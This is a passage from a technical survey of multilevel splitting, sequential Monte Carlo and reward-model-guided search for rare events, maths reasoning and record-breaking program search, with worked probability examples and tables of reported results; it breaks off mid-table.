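P(score > L₆) = P(score > L₁) × P(score > L₂ | score > L₁) × … × P(score > L₆ | score > L₅)

A probability of one in a million can be the product of six factors of one in ten. If scores are Gaussian, the six score levels lie 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Each new level multiplies the computation needed for independent sampling by ten, but adds only one round to splitting. The computation needed for splitting grows with the logarithm of the rarity, provided every round is about equally easy.

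Splitting requires a way to sample from the outputs above a level. This is simple for prefixes, because the generator can write new continuations of any prefix that passed. For complete outputs, the usual method copies the survivors and makes random changes to the copies, undoing any change that lowers the score below the level. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) names two practical difficulties: estimating the conditional probabilities efficiently and choosing the levels. Adaptive versions set each level from the current scores, for example so that the top 40% always survive.

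### Six steps of one in ten

Suppose a correct solution to the maths problem needs six steps of equal length, and the generator gets each step right with probability 0.1 if the earlier ones are right. On average, one complete solution in a million is then correct, so independent sampling needs about 3 million solutions for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution.

With a perfect check after each step, the user can sample 46 versions of the first step, keep a correct one, sample 46 continuations of it, and so on. All 46 versions of a step are wrong with probability 0.9^46, or 0.8%, so all six steps succeed with probability 95%. Each of the 276 attempts covers a sixth of a solution, so the total work equals that of 46 complete solutions, about 65,000 times less than without the checks. A user who moves on at the first correct version of each step does the work of only ten complete solutions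 on average.

Most of the saving comes from keeping correct steps. A user who abandons each solution at its first wrong step but then starts again from the beginning writes 1.11 steps per attempt on average instead of six, which reduces the work by a factor of only 5.4.

The example assumes that checking takes no work, that a wrong step permanently ruins the solution, and that every correct prefix is equally easy to continue. It also assumes that every step is equally likely to be correct. If one step had a chance of one in 10,000 and the other five about 0.4 each, the overall probability would still be about one in a million, but the average work would rise from the equivalent of 10 solutions to about 1,700.

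Searching in stages also assumes that the early steps partly determine whether the output succeeds. The value of a prefix is the probability that the generator will finish it correctly, and the average value over the generator's prefixes of a given length equals the overall success rate p. Selecting prefixes helps only if some have much higher values than others. If every half-finished solution had the same one-in-a-million chance of success, even a perfect check could not improve the odds by choosing among them.

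### When the check lets errors through

Suppose the check always passes a correct prefix but also passes a wrong one with probability f. The user keeps the first version of each step that passes. If the earlier steps are right, the retained version is sound with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

At f = 0.1 this is 53%, and all six steps are sound in only 0.53^6, or about 2%, of runs. That is still a large saving, as the table shows. Its last column includes the work wasted on unsound runs, measured in complete solutions:

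| Chance f of passing a wrong prefix | Runs that end sound | Average work per sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 390 |
| 0.3 | 0.039% | 8,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.0036% | 54,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

At f = 0.1, a 95% chance of a correct solution takes 140 runs, which is as much work as generating about 1,200 solutions instead of 3 million. At f = 1, the check passes everything, so the procedure is equivalent to independent sampling.

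These savings require an exact checker for the finished solutions. At f = 0.1, 98% of these solutions are wrong despite passing all six intermediate checks, and a user without an exact checker could not identify the correct 2%.

Rejecting correct prefixes does less harm. A check that rejects half of the correct prefixes but never passes a wrong one only doubles the work, from 10 solutions to 20.

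### Sequential Monte Carlo

The runs above commit to one prefix at a time, whereas sequential Monte Carlo keeps N prefixes, called particles. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for language models that have a process reward model, which scores prefixes. At each step, the generator extends every particle, and each particle's weight is its new score divided by its old one. The algorithm then samples N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so prefixes whose scores have improved tend to gain copies while others tend to disappear.

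Competition between particles makes a weak check more effective. At f = 0.1, a continuation of a sound prefix passes with probability 0.19 and a continuation of an unsound one with probability 0.1, so unsound families shrink relative to sound ones. The probability of producing a sound solution that passes all six checks is 10^−6. For each of the six places where a first error could occur, the probability of making that error and still passing every check is 0.9 × 10^−6. In a large population, 1/(1 + 6 × 0.9), or 16%, of the final survivors are therefore sound, compared with 2% for separate runs.

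Golowich and colleagues prove a bound for T steps and N particles. The ideal target here is the generator's own distribution restricted to correct outputs. The probability of any event under the algorithm differs from its probability under that target by at most

T √( C(D + 1) / N )

C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the chance of success, and D measures the error in the scores. For the six-step example with a perfect check, T = 6, C = 10 and D = 0, so 36,000 particles guarantee a correct solution with probability 90%. The simple arithmetic above gave only 46 attempts per step, so a worst-case bound can be far higher than the number needed.

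The bound also implies that longer outputs need more particles. Golowich and colleagues prove that this algorithm can need a number of particles proportional to √T even when the scores are perfect, so some dependence on length is unavoidable. This happens because particles compete with each other at every step, which lets random fluctuations build up. They propose a variant that accepts or rejects each continuation by comparing it only with its own prefix, and this variant needs only one particle if the scores are perfect.

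### How accurate the intermediate scores must be

Perfect scores have a simple consistency property. The score of a prefix equals the average score of its continuations one step later. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure how badly real scores violate it. Their Bellman error ε is the smallest number such that the two sides never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that in the worst case any procedure that approximates the target distribution takes time proportional to at least

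(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

For 100 steps, this factor is 1.9 if ε is 1%, about 570 if ε is 10%, and more than 500 billion if ε is 50%, so the tolerable error shrinks as outputs get longer. Zhu and Lu show that if ε is no larger than a constant divided by T, sequential Monte Carlo needs time proportional to T². Without intermediate guidance, the worst-case time is exponential in T.

These results concern faithful sampling, in which every kind of correct solution must appear as often as it should. Less faithful sampling can be enough for someone who needs only one correct solution. Golowich and colleagues compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-N on the MATH500 problems, using 32 particles or samples and 100 runs per problem. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. But when they varied the sharpness of the scores on ten of the problems, settings with a larger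 estimated error often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong prefixes but also lose some kinds of correct solution.

### Improving a complete output

The same reasoning applies when the generator edits a parent. Suppose that fresh outputs have standard Gaussian scores, that the best so far scores 3, and that the user wants one above 4. Two kinds of edit have very different prospects:

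| New outputs | Mean score | SD | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0 | 1 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 31,600 |
| Bold edits of the parent | 2.5 | 0.7 | 24% | 1 in 62 |
| Small edits of the parent | 2.9 | 0.2 | 31% | 1 in 53 million |

Bold edits usually make the parent worse, yet they score above 4 about 500 times as often as fresh samples. Small edits improve the parent more often, but almost never by a whole point. Editing therefore has an advantage when edits exceed the score the user wants more often than fresh samples do.

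Small edits can still be worthwhile if their gains accumulate, as searches for record-breaking programs require. Suppose each improved output becomes the new parent, and the score changes from editing it have the same distribution as before. Reaching a score of 4 then takes about 28 small edits on average. If scores have a maximum, this assumption eventually fails, because fewer edits can improve on a parent as its score approaches that maximum.

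### What goes wrong

Both kinds of search fail when intermediate scores are uninformative. A password checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives no reason to keep one wrong guess over another, so search does no better than independent guessing.

Dead ends that score well are worse, because they draw effort away from better candidates. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) examines prefixes after which a trained model made a mistake. Sampling again from these prefixes gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Erasing the last token before sampling raised this to 37%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%. The problem had therefore often begun several tokens before the visible mistake, and a procedure that only extends its prefixes cannot go back to fix it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a method that sometimes erases tokens, and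 proves guarantees for it when the scores are imperfect. The equivalent dead end for edits is a parent that scores well but has a design that small changes cannot improve, so escaping it takes a larger edit or a fresh sample.

Selection also reduces diversity. Suppose ten prefixes pass a check, the generator writes ten continuations of each, and ten of those 100 pass the next check at random. On average, they come from only 6.7 of the ten earlier prefixes. After many rounds, all the survivors descend from one prefix and share any mistake it contained. Always editing the current best output has the same effect immediately.

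Counting samples understates the compute that edits use, because the generator has to read the parent output each time. If the original prompt is 500 tokens and the parent is 2,000, each request is 2,500 tokens, five times as long as the prompt alone. Including more earlier outputs makes the request even longer.

Search can also take longer even when it needs less computation. Continuing prefixes adds little time, since the 46 versions of each step can be generated in parallel and six steps take about as long as one complete solution. Golowich and colleagues note that sequential Monte Carlo runs in parallel time proportional to the output's length, whereas the backtracking method takes time at least proportional to the square of that length. Editing is slower, because each generation can start only after the previous generation's outputs are complete. Twenty generations take at least twenty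 times as long as a single batch of independent samples.

### Rare predictions in small language models

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to transformers with one, two and four layers to estimate how often random input text would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions.

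Text is hard to change in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu worked with activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its prediction. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, and it is negative for most activations. At each score level, the algorithm keeps the top 40% of 2,000 activations and refills the population with copies of them. It then tries 900 small random moves on each activation and rejects any that would take the score below that level.

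At 40% per level, splitting needs about 13 levels to reach the most common of these events and about 23 to reach the rarest, or roughly 23 million and 41 million score evaluations per token. With 23 million random inputs, direct sampling would see the most common event about 230 times. With 41 million, it would have a 4% chance of seeing the rarest event at least once. Judged by the number of evaluations, splitting is worthwhile only for the rarer events, although each of its evaluations takes less compute because it runs only the model's last stage. Splitting also has to start again for each token, while direct sampling measures every token at once.

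Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with three other shortcuts. Two search for input texts that trigger the token and correct for the bias in the search (ITGIS and MHIS in the table). Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits activations into two components and recombines them as if they were independent. For the two-layer model, the times and average losses were:

| Method | Seconds per estimate | Loss, errors in both directions equally costly | Loss, underestimates more costly |
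|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 408 | 51 | 20,500 |
| QLD | 1.3 | 54 | 2,000 |
| ITGIS | 72 | 443 | 338,000 |
| MHIS | 132 | 453 | 285,000 |

The text searches often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. QLD tended to overestimate, which helps when underestimates are penalized more heavily. When both errors were penalized equally, splitting clearly led on the one-layer model, 17 against 67, and the four-layer model, 28 against 47. But it took about 300 times as long as QLD, and its lead was less consistent after Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference values. Reference values for rare events are noisy because even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event.

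The worst failures of splitting were estimates more than a thousand times too low. Repeating the procedure would not have revealed them, because runs for the same token agreed closely. Parulekar and Liu traced them to the formula used to approximate the true distribution of activations. On one hard input distribution, a Gaussian formula gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of 12 tokens. Their usual heavy-tailed formula did so for one token, and a formula with an even heavier tail did so for none. Splitting can therefore sample the tail of the approximate distribution thoroughly and still give an estimate that is far too low, because that tail is too thin. Some of the activations it reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

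### Heatwaves from a diffusion model

Sequential Monte Carlo had a clearer advantage in Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. A diffusion model generates data such as an image or a weather map by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The partly denoised samples correspond to prefixes.

At each step, Subedi and colleagues' method nudges every particle towards the rare event, using the model's current prediction of the final result. It then adjusts each particle's weight to correct for how much the nudge changed that particle's probability. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the method resamples, then moves the copies randomly to restore diversity. Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimated probability is correct on average for the sampler as run, however poor the nudges are, and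 that poor nudges only make the estimates vary more.

Their main test used a climate emulator, a model trained to imitate an expensive climate simulation. They estimated the chance of a July both extremely hot and extremely dry in the Pacific Northwest, the region of the 2021 heatwave. Each estimate used 1,024 particles and 200 denoising steps, and about 10 million ordinary samples supplied the reference values. The spread in the table is the standard deviation over 16 runs, relative to the reference:

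| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Spread between runs | Saving over independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 320 | 0.97 | 7% | 9-fold |
| 1 in 4,700 | 0.99 | 11% | 47-fold |
| 1 in 72,000 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413-fold |

The savings already account for the compute used in steering. A steered sample takes seven to eight times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to the reported figures. The savings are larger for rarer events because the spread of the steered estimates hardly changes, while the number of independent samples needed for the same precision rises in inverse proportion to the event's probability. If the spread stayed near 8% for more common events too, independent sampling would be as efficient as steering at a probability of about 2%.

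This case is favourable for search because the event is a threshold on regional averages, so a half-denoised map already gives a smooth signal of how close it is to the threshold and which way to move. The design of the signal still mattered. At the rarest level, scoring heat and dryness jointly gave a quarter of the spread that multiplying separate scores did.

The current guess is unreliable while a sample is still mostly noise, so the method applies the nudges gradually. The moves that restore diversity rely on a property that trained networks may not have, and Subedi and colleagues switch them off near the end of denoising. Using a limited number of denoising steps also introduces a bias, which grew as events became rarer in their tests on a simple mixture of Gaussians. The estimates describe the emulator's climate, which may differ from the real climate in the extremes being estimated.

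### Sentences that must contain given phrases

Neither study looked for text that a user would want. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *LatticeBridge*, tested sequential Monte Carlo with splitting on 2,610 writing tasks, where an output succeeds only if it contains up to three required phrases. Progress is easy to measure, because a program can track how much of each phrase has appeared. Every 12 tokens, the method ranks 96 particles by weight and progress, then refills the population from the top fifth. The generator was a small recurrent network:

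| Task | Best-of-16: success | Seconds | Search: success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given concepts (CommonGen) | 0% | 0.71 | 75.8% | 0.50 |
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 39.1% | 0.73 | 47.3% | 0.67 |
| Short biographies (WikiBio) | 0.2% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.83 |

Search took no longer than best-of-16 on any task. However, besides splitting, the method makes tokens that advance a required phrase more likely, so it samples from an altered generator, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Search succeeded more often, but its restaurant descriptions covered less of the other source information than those of best-of-16 (53% against 63%), and both its descriptions and its biographies overlapped less with reference texts written for the same input.

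## Continuing from promising partial answers in mathematics

A program can count how much of a required phrase a text already contains, but it can't measure how close a partial solution is to the right answer, so search in mathematics has to estimate this. It can have the generator finish the same partial solution dozens of times and look at the scores of the finished solutions. A process reward model needs less compute because it scores the partial solution directly, but its scores may be poor predictors of whether that partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

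### Finding a good prefix and staying with it

Li, Qian and Mou took the first option in Scaling-Law Guided search, which uses their tail predictor to decide which prefix gets most of the samples.

With a budget of N = 1,000 samples, the generator writes K = 8 prefixes of 100 tokens each. It then writes m = 65 continuations of each prefix, 520 samples in total, and the reward model scores them all. For each prefix, the predictor estimates the best score that the remaining budget would reach from there. The generator then generates the other 480 samples from the prefix with the highest estimate. This may not be the prefix with the highest average score, because over that many samples a prefix with a lower mean but a wider spread can produce a higher best score. The method returns the highest-scoring output from either stage. With smaller budgets, it uses five prefixes with 50 continuations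 each at N = 500, and two with 20 each at N = 100.

Li, Qian and Mou add a pilot step whenever K is no larger than m, as it is in every budget they list. The generator first writes m complete solutions, and the search keeps the prefixes of the K that score highest. The trials therefore start from prefixes that have each already led to one solution with a good score.

### The gain over best-of-N when all scores are Gaussian

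To compare the method with best-of-N, Li, Qian and Mou analyse a case without the pilot step. Each prefix has its own mean score, and these means follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. The continuations of any one prefix vary around its mean with standard deviation σ₁. An independent sample combines a random prefix with a random continuation, so the two variances add. The expected best of N samples is then above the overall mean by

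√(σ₀² + σ₁²) × E(N)

where E(N) is the standard Gaussian value as before. Search looks for a good prefix first and a good continuation second. If m is large enough to reveal each prefix's mean accurately, search gains at least

σ₀ E(K) + σ₁ E(N − Km)

All of these E values grow like √(2 log N), so for very large N, comparing independent sampling with search reduces to comparing √(σ₀² + σ₁²) with σ₀ + σ₁. With σ₀ = 3 and σ₁ = 4, these are 5 and 7. Independent sampling finds an exceptional continuation of an exceptional prefix only when both occur in the same sample, whereas search can find the prefix first and then the continuation.

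The advantage disappears if either standard deviation is zero, because the sum and the square root are then equal. If all prefixes are equally good, continuing one is only as good as starting again. If every continuation of a prefix gets the same score, a search that tries 65 continuations of each prefix does worse than best-of-N, because it produces only a few different scores.

Li, Qian and Mou express the advantage as a larger budget. With t = σ₁/σ₀ and N large enough, they prove that search with N samples does at least as well as independent sampling with N^(1+γ), where

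γ = √2 t / [4(t + 1) √(1 + t²)]

The exponent depends only on the ratio of the two spreads, and swapping them leaves it unchanged. It is largest when they are equal. Then t = 1 and γ = √2/(8√2) = 1/8, so 1,000 samples are worth 1,000^1.125, or about 2,370:

| Ratio t of the two spreads | γ | Independent samples matched by 1,000 | Matched by 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2,370 | 5.6 million |
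| 2 or 1/2 | 0.105 | 2,070 | 4.3 million |
| 10 or 1/10 | 0.032 | 1,250 | 1.6 million |
| 100 or 1/100 | 0.0035 | 1,020 | 1.05 million |

The theorem holds only above a minimum N that depends on t, so it may not cover the smaller budgets. When it holds, the gain can be much larger than the theorem guarantees. For equal spreads and N = 1,000, the schedule in the proof has about 71 prefixes with seven continuations each. With the exact values of E and a correction for errors in the estimated means, the formulas give a score that independent sampling would need about 6,000 samples to match.

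The schedule in the experiments is very different, and the pilot step matters more there. With both spreads equal to 1, eight random prefixes with 65 continuations each would give a best score about 4.5 above the overall mean, slightly less than the 4.6 from best-of-1,000. Taking the eight prefixes from the best of 65 pilot solutions raises this to about 5.2. Much of the method's practical benefit may therefore come from the pilot step rather than from the tail predictor.

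A second theorem allows prefixes to differ in spread as well as in mean. It compares the search with an ideal method that is given every prefix's tail in advance, but can choose from only N/2m prefixes and draw only N/2m samples from the best one. The search falls short of this method by at most a constant times log N/√m, which goes to zero if m grows faster than (log N)². Li, Qian and Mou suggest setting m to (log N)³. At N = 1,000 that is 330, which would allow only one or two prefixes, so the experiments set m to a fifth of that.

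### Higher rewards on competition problems

Li, Qian and Mou tested the search on AMC 2023, a set of 40 American competition problems, and on the 30 problems each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The generators were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters. The results are sums of the highest reward found for each problem. Search beat best-of-N on all three exams, with both generators and at every budget. The figures for AIME 2024 include:

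| Generator | N | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 300 | 36.9 | 59.5 |
| Llama 1B | 1,000 | 92.9 | 120.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 1,000 | 247.1 | 256.0 |

The search result at N = 300 comes from the best of several combinations of K and m. At N = 1,000, the gain is 0.9 points per problem for the Llama model and 0.3 for the Qwen model. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce rule, an annotator would prefer the search's output 71% of the time for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

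Li, Qian and Mou also claim that search can match best-of-N with half the budget, but some of their supporting figures conflict with the table. They give best-of-1,000 with the Qwen model a score of 337.9 on AIME 2024, while the table gives 247.1. For the Llama model, they give search a score of 133.9 at N = 500, higher than its 120.2 at N = 1,000. These figures may belong to a different exam. Another of their experiments supports the claim better. In it, search with the Llama model scored 91.2 at N = 500 on AIME 2024, close to the 92.9 of best-of-1,000.

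That experiment also tested whether predicting the tail was worthwhile. Choosing the prefix with the highest mean score instead gave 61.5 at the same budget, a loss of one point per problem. The difference supports looking at the top of each prefix's distribution. But each tail fit used only about five scores, so a simpler rule, such as continuing from the prefix with the highest score so far, might do as well. The search also kept its advantage when Li, Qian and Mou replaced the Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one.

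All three exams have answer keys, but none of these results is an accuracy figure, so they don't show whether the search solved more problems. If the answers in the upper tail of the reward distribution are wrong, a method that reaches the tail with fewer samples will also reach wrong answers sooner. Li, Qian and Mou leave the reward model's errors to future work.

### Beam search with a process reward model

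Beam search extends several prefixes in parallel, usually by one reasoning step at a time. The generator writes several possible next steps for each prefix, a process reward model scores the results, and only the highest-scoring prefixes continue. Scoring takes little compute, so the search can select at every step instead of only once.

In an influential early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. They finished each prefix many times and trained the process reward model on the results, so that its score would predict how often a prefix leads to a correct answer.

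Snell, in *Scaling TestTime Compute*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the comparison. Beam search performed best at small budgets, but at large ones best-of-N did about as well. A version that looked ahead by writing several further steps before scoring each prefix generally did worse, because looking ahead used up so much of the budget. The results also depended on difficulty:

| Questions | Result |
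|---|---|
| Easy | Beam search showed signs of over-optimisation |
| Medium and hard | Beam search beat best-of-N |
| Hardest | Every method struggled |

Differences in how informative the prefix scores are would explain this pattern. On an easy question, most prefixes lead to a correct answer, so differences between their scores are largely errors, and repeated selection favours prefixes that were scored too high. On a harder question, some prefixes are much better than others, and the scores can help identify them. On the hardest questions, the generator hardly ever writes a good prefix, so even perfect scores would help little.

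Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty performed nearly as well as best-of-N, or better, with as little as a quarter of the computation. Snell and colleagues also found that, on problems where a small model already had some success, extra sampling could let it beat a model 14 times as large using the same total computation. The models they tested are now old, and to choose a method this way, a user would first have to estimate how hard each question is.

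### Why the lead disappears at larger budgets

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) examined why beam search loses its lead. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. One kind of scoring model rated the correctness of each step, and another estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. They compared both methods by pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct, so the comparison left out the difficulty of choosing the final answer.

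On GSM8K, beam search with step scores beat independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method finished one solution. At 16 finished solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. The decline was steeper for harder problems. The table gives the difference in percentage points between beam search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH, using estimates of final success:

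| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the difference on that level was +1.2 points with one finished solution and −32.8 with 32. The scores were less reliable on these unfamiliar problems, which removed nearly all of the benefit with one solution and worsened the loss with 32.

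Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions favours beam search, because the generator wrote eight candidates per step for every path that the search kept. Each finished beam-search solution therefore required roughly as much generated text as eight independent solutions, so 32 required roughly as much as 256. With equal computation, beam search's early lead would be smaller and its later loss larger.

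To find the cause, Yu and colleagues looked at failed searches that kept eight paths from 64 candidates. For each candidate prefix, the generator wrote four continuations on GSM8K or 16 on MATH, and a prefix counted as valid if any of them reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid prefixes available at every step but at some point discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator failed to write a valid prefix at some step.

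This test of validity is lenient. A prefix whose continuations succeed only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing it with 16 continuations, so some of the discarded prefixes were unlikely to succeed anyway. But the scores also failed a more direct test. As Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates for the first step, up to 256, more problems had at least one valid prefix, but the number of problems on which the scoring models selected a valid prefix rose little and sometimes fell.

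These results are consistent with the finding by Snell and colleagues that the two methods perform similarly at large budgets. In that study, both methods used a reward model to choose the final answer, so best-of-N could also lose correct solutions it had sampled. Yu and colleagues credit independent sampling with every correct solution it finds. Discarding prefixes early can therefore do more harm when an exact checker is available for finished answers than when a reward model chooses among them.

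### Scores that are weakest where search needs them

The reward model chose the final answer in a broader comparison by Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model that accompanies it and averaged the accuracy over 23 sets of maths problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
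|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping four prefixes | 71.9% |
| Keeping the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Keeping the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, but both search methods generated considerably more tokens. With the same number of tokens, best-of-N could have drawn more than eight samples.

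At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so the reward model missed a correct solution on about 7%. Its scores were even less useful for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search makes its first selections using these weaker early scores, while best-of-N uses only the more reliable later ones.

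Accuracy was no higher with 20 candidates for each next step than with 6. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps sampling next steps until the expected gain in score falls below a set threshold, and its accuracy was 71.4% at best. Maximising the score more effectively helps little when the score is a poor guide to correctness.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids some of this weakness by scoring only finished solutions. It extends a promising prefix, has the generator complete the solution, and uses the final score to update its estimate for every prefix along the way. Its average rank was the best of the tree searches and about equal to that of best-of-8. Scaling-Law Guided search also evaluates prefixes by their finished solutions. Both methods use extra samples to compare prefixes more reliably.

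Greedy best-first search did far worse than the others. It repeatedly extends the unfinished prefix with the highest score, regardless of length, until it completes one solution. It therefore has to compare an early step of one attempt with a late step of another, and an unreliable step score may be an especially poor basis for that comparison. Adding a preference for longer prefixes raised its accuracy only to 48.1%.

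The scores were also more informative on GSM8K and MATH, which the reward model's training covered, than on other problems. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one reward model, so a better reward model could change the ranking.

### Making the search trust its scores less

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) keeps the generator and process reward model unchanged but adds a penalty to the step scores, in a procedure called maximin search. On MATH500, with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct as the generator and a budget of 64, the results were:

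| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, without a reward model | 53.0% |
| Best-of-N | 65.8% |
| Step-level search with a process reward model | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 70.2% |

With unmodified step scores, search solved only three more problems out of 500 than best-of-N. With the penalty, it solved another 19. Since the reward model was the same, the prefix scores did contain useful information, but the unmodified search had also selected some prefixes because of errors in their scores.

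Maximin search had the best result, or tied for it, in 14 of 16 combinations of generator, dataset and budget. At a budget of 16, it added only 0.27% to the running time. It improved on the unpenalised step-level search by an average of 17% to 35% in relative terms, but such percentages can look impressive on small benchmarks. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy doubled from 6.7% to 13.3% with four problems solved instead of two.

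### Formal proofs

Formal mathematics has an exact check for partial work. Each step of a proof in Lean transforms the goals, which are the statements still to be proved. In whole-proof sampling, a generator writes a complete proof and submits it once. In proof search, it submits one step at a time, and Lean immediately rejects illegal steps and shows the remaining goals after a legal one. The check doesn't measure progress, so a legal step can still lead to a dead end, for instance by replacing a true goal with a stronger statement that is false.

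How much proof search saves therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the generator makes. Take the earlier example of six steps with a 10% chance each, where whole-proof sampling needs a million attempts on average. Suppose the search keeps the first version of each step that Lean accepts, and starts again if the finished proof fails. If the generator writes legal steps at the same rate everywhere, including in dead ends, the average work is:

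| Share of steps that are legal | Work per correct proof, in complete proofs | Saving over whole-proof sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 3,100-fold |
| 40% | 10,200 | 98-fold |
| 90% | 590,000 | 1.7-fold |

A generator that rarely writes illegal steps gains little from this kind of search, because nearly all of its failures are legal dead ends. Showing it the remaining goals before it writes the next step may still help by raising the 10% chance. To choose between legal steps, proof search needs an estimate of which goals the generator can prove, and a learned estimate can be wrong in the same ways as a process reward model. A bad estimate can waste computation or make the search miss a proof, but Lean will still reject any incorrect proof.

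## Searching for programs that beat a known record

For many open problems, an exact checker can return a number, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof. One such problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that an arrangement is valid and add up the radii. Beating the record takes only one arrangement with a larger sum, however poor the other attempts are.

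The generator usually writes a program that produces the arrangement instead of writing the arrangement directly. That program can contain its own numerical optimiser. One of the best circle-packing programs so far starts from 128 layouts and refines each with a standard optimisation routine. A single output can therefore run a long search, so independent sampling works better than it would if the generator had to write all 78 coordinates and radii itself.

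### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Most systems for this kind of problem repeatedly choose a parent program, ask the generator to improve it, run the new version, and store it with its score. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established this pattern. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) points out that FunSearch was already elaborate. It kept separate populations to keep its programs varied, chose parents according to their scores, and showed the generator several earlier programs at once so that it could combine them.

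AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, applied the pattern on a larger scale, and researchers usually compare later systems against its results. It raised the best known sum of radii for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.63586. It also raised the largest number of 11-dimensional spheres known to fit around and touch a central sphere from 592 to 593. ShinkaEvolve (2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples. It uses more complex rules for choosing parents and rejects programs that are not novel enough.

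These records show that the systems work, but not how much the loop contributes, because the generator, the wording of the prompt, the starting program and the number of attempts also affect the results. To isolate the loop's contribution, researchers have to compare it with independent sampling that uses the same generator, prompt and budget.

### Google's tree search for scientific software

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system that writes software with a measurable quality score, such as programs that forecast hospital admissions. It keeps every program in a tree, attached to its parent, and any of them can become the next parent. The system picks the program with the highest value of

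rank + c × (1/n) × √V_total / (1 + V)

Here the rank is the program's position when the programs are ordered by score, and n is the number of programs in the tree. V is 1 for a new program and rises by 1 with each descendant, V_total is the sum of all V values, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1.

Suppose ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, with n = 100 and V_total = 900. If the best program has 28 descendants, its value is 1 + 0.01. A program with no descendants gets its rank plus 0.15, so the system tries it before the best program if its rank is above 0.86. The system therefore concentrates on the top programs but turns to neglected ones after many attempts at one line of edits.

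Scores tend to rise in sudden jumps and level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. One task is batch integration, which removes differences between laboratories from gene-activity data on single cells. In the most successful run, attempt 429 added a correction step from a different published method. On data the search had not used, the final program scored 14% higher than the best published method.

In a later comparison, Aygün and colleagues ran best-of-N and tree search with five generators. The figures are the best of three runs, and the forecasting task concerns flu:

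| Generator | Batch integration (higher is better): best-of-N | Search | Forecast error (lower is better): best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
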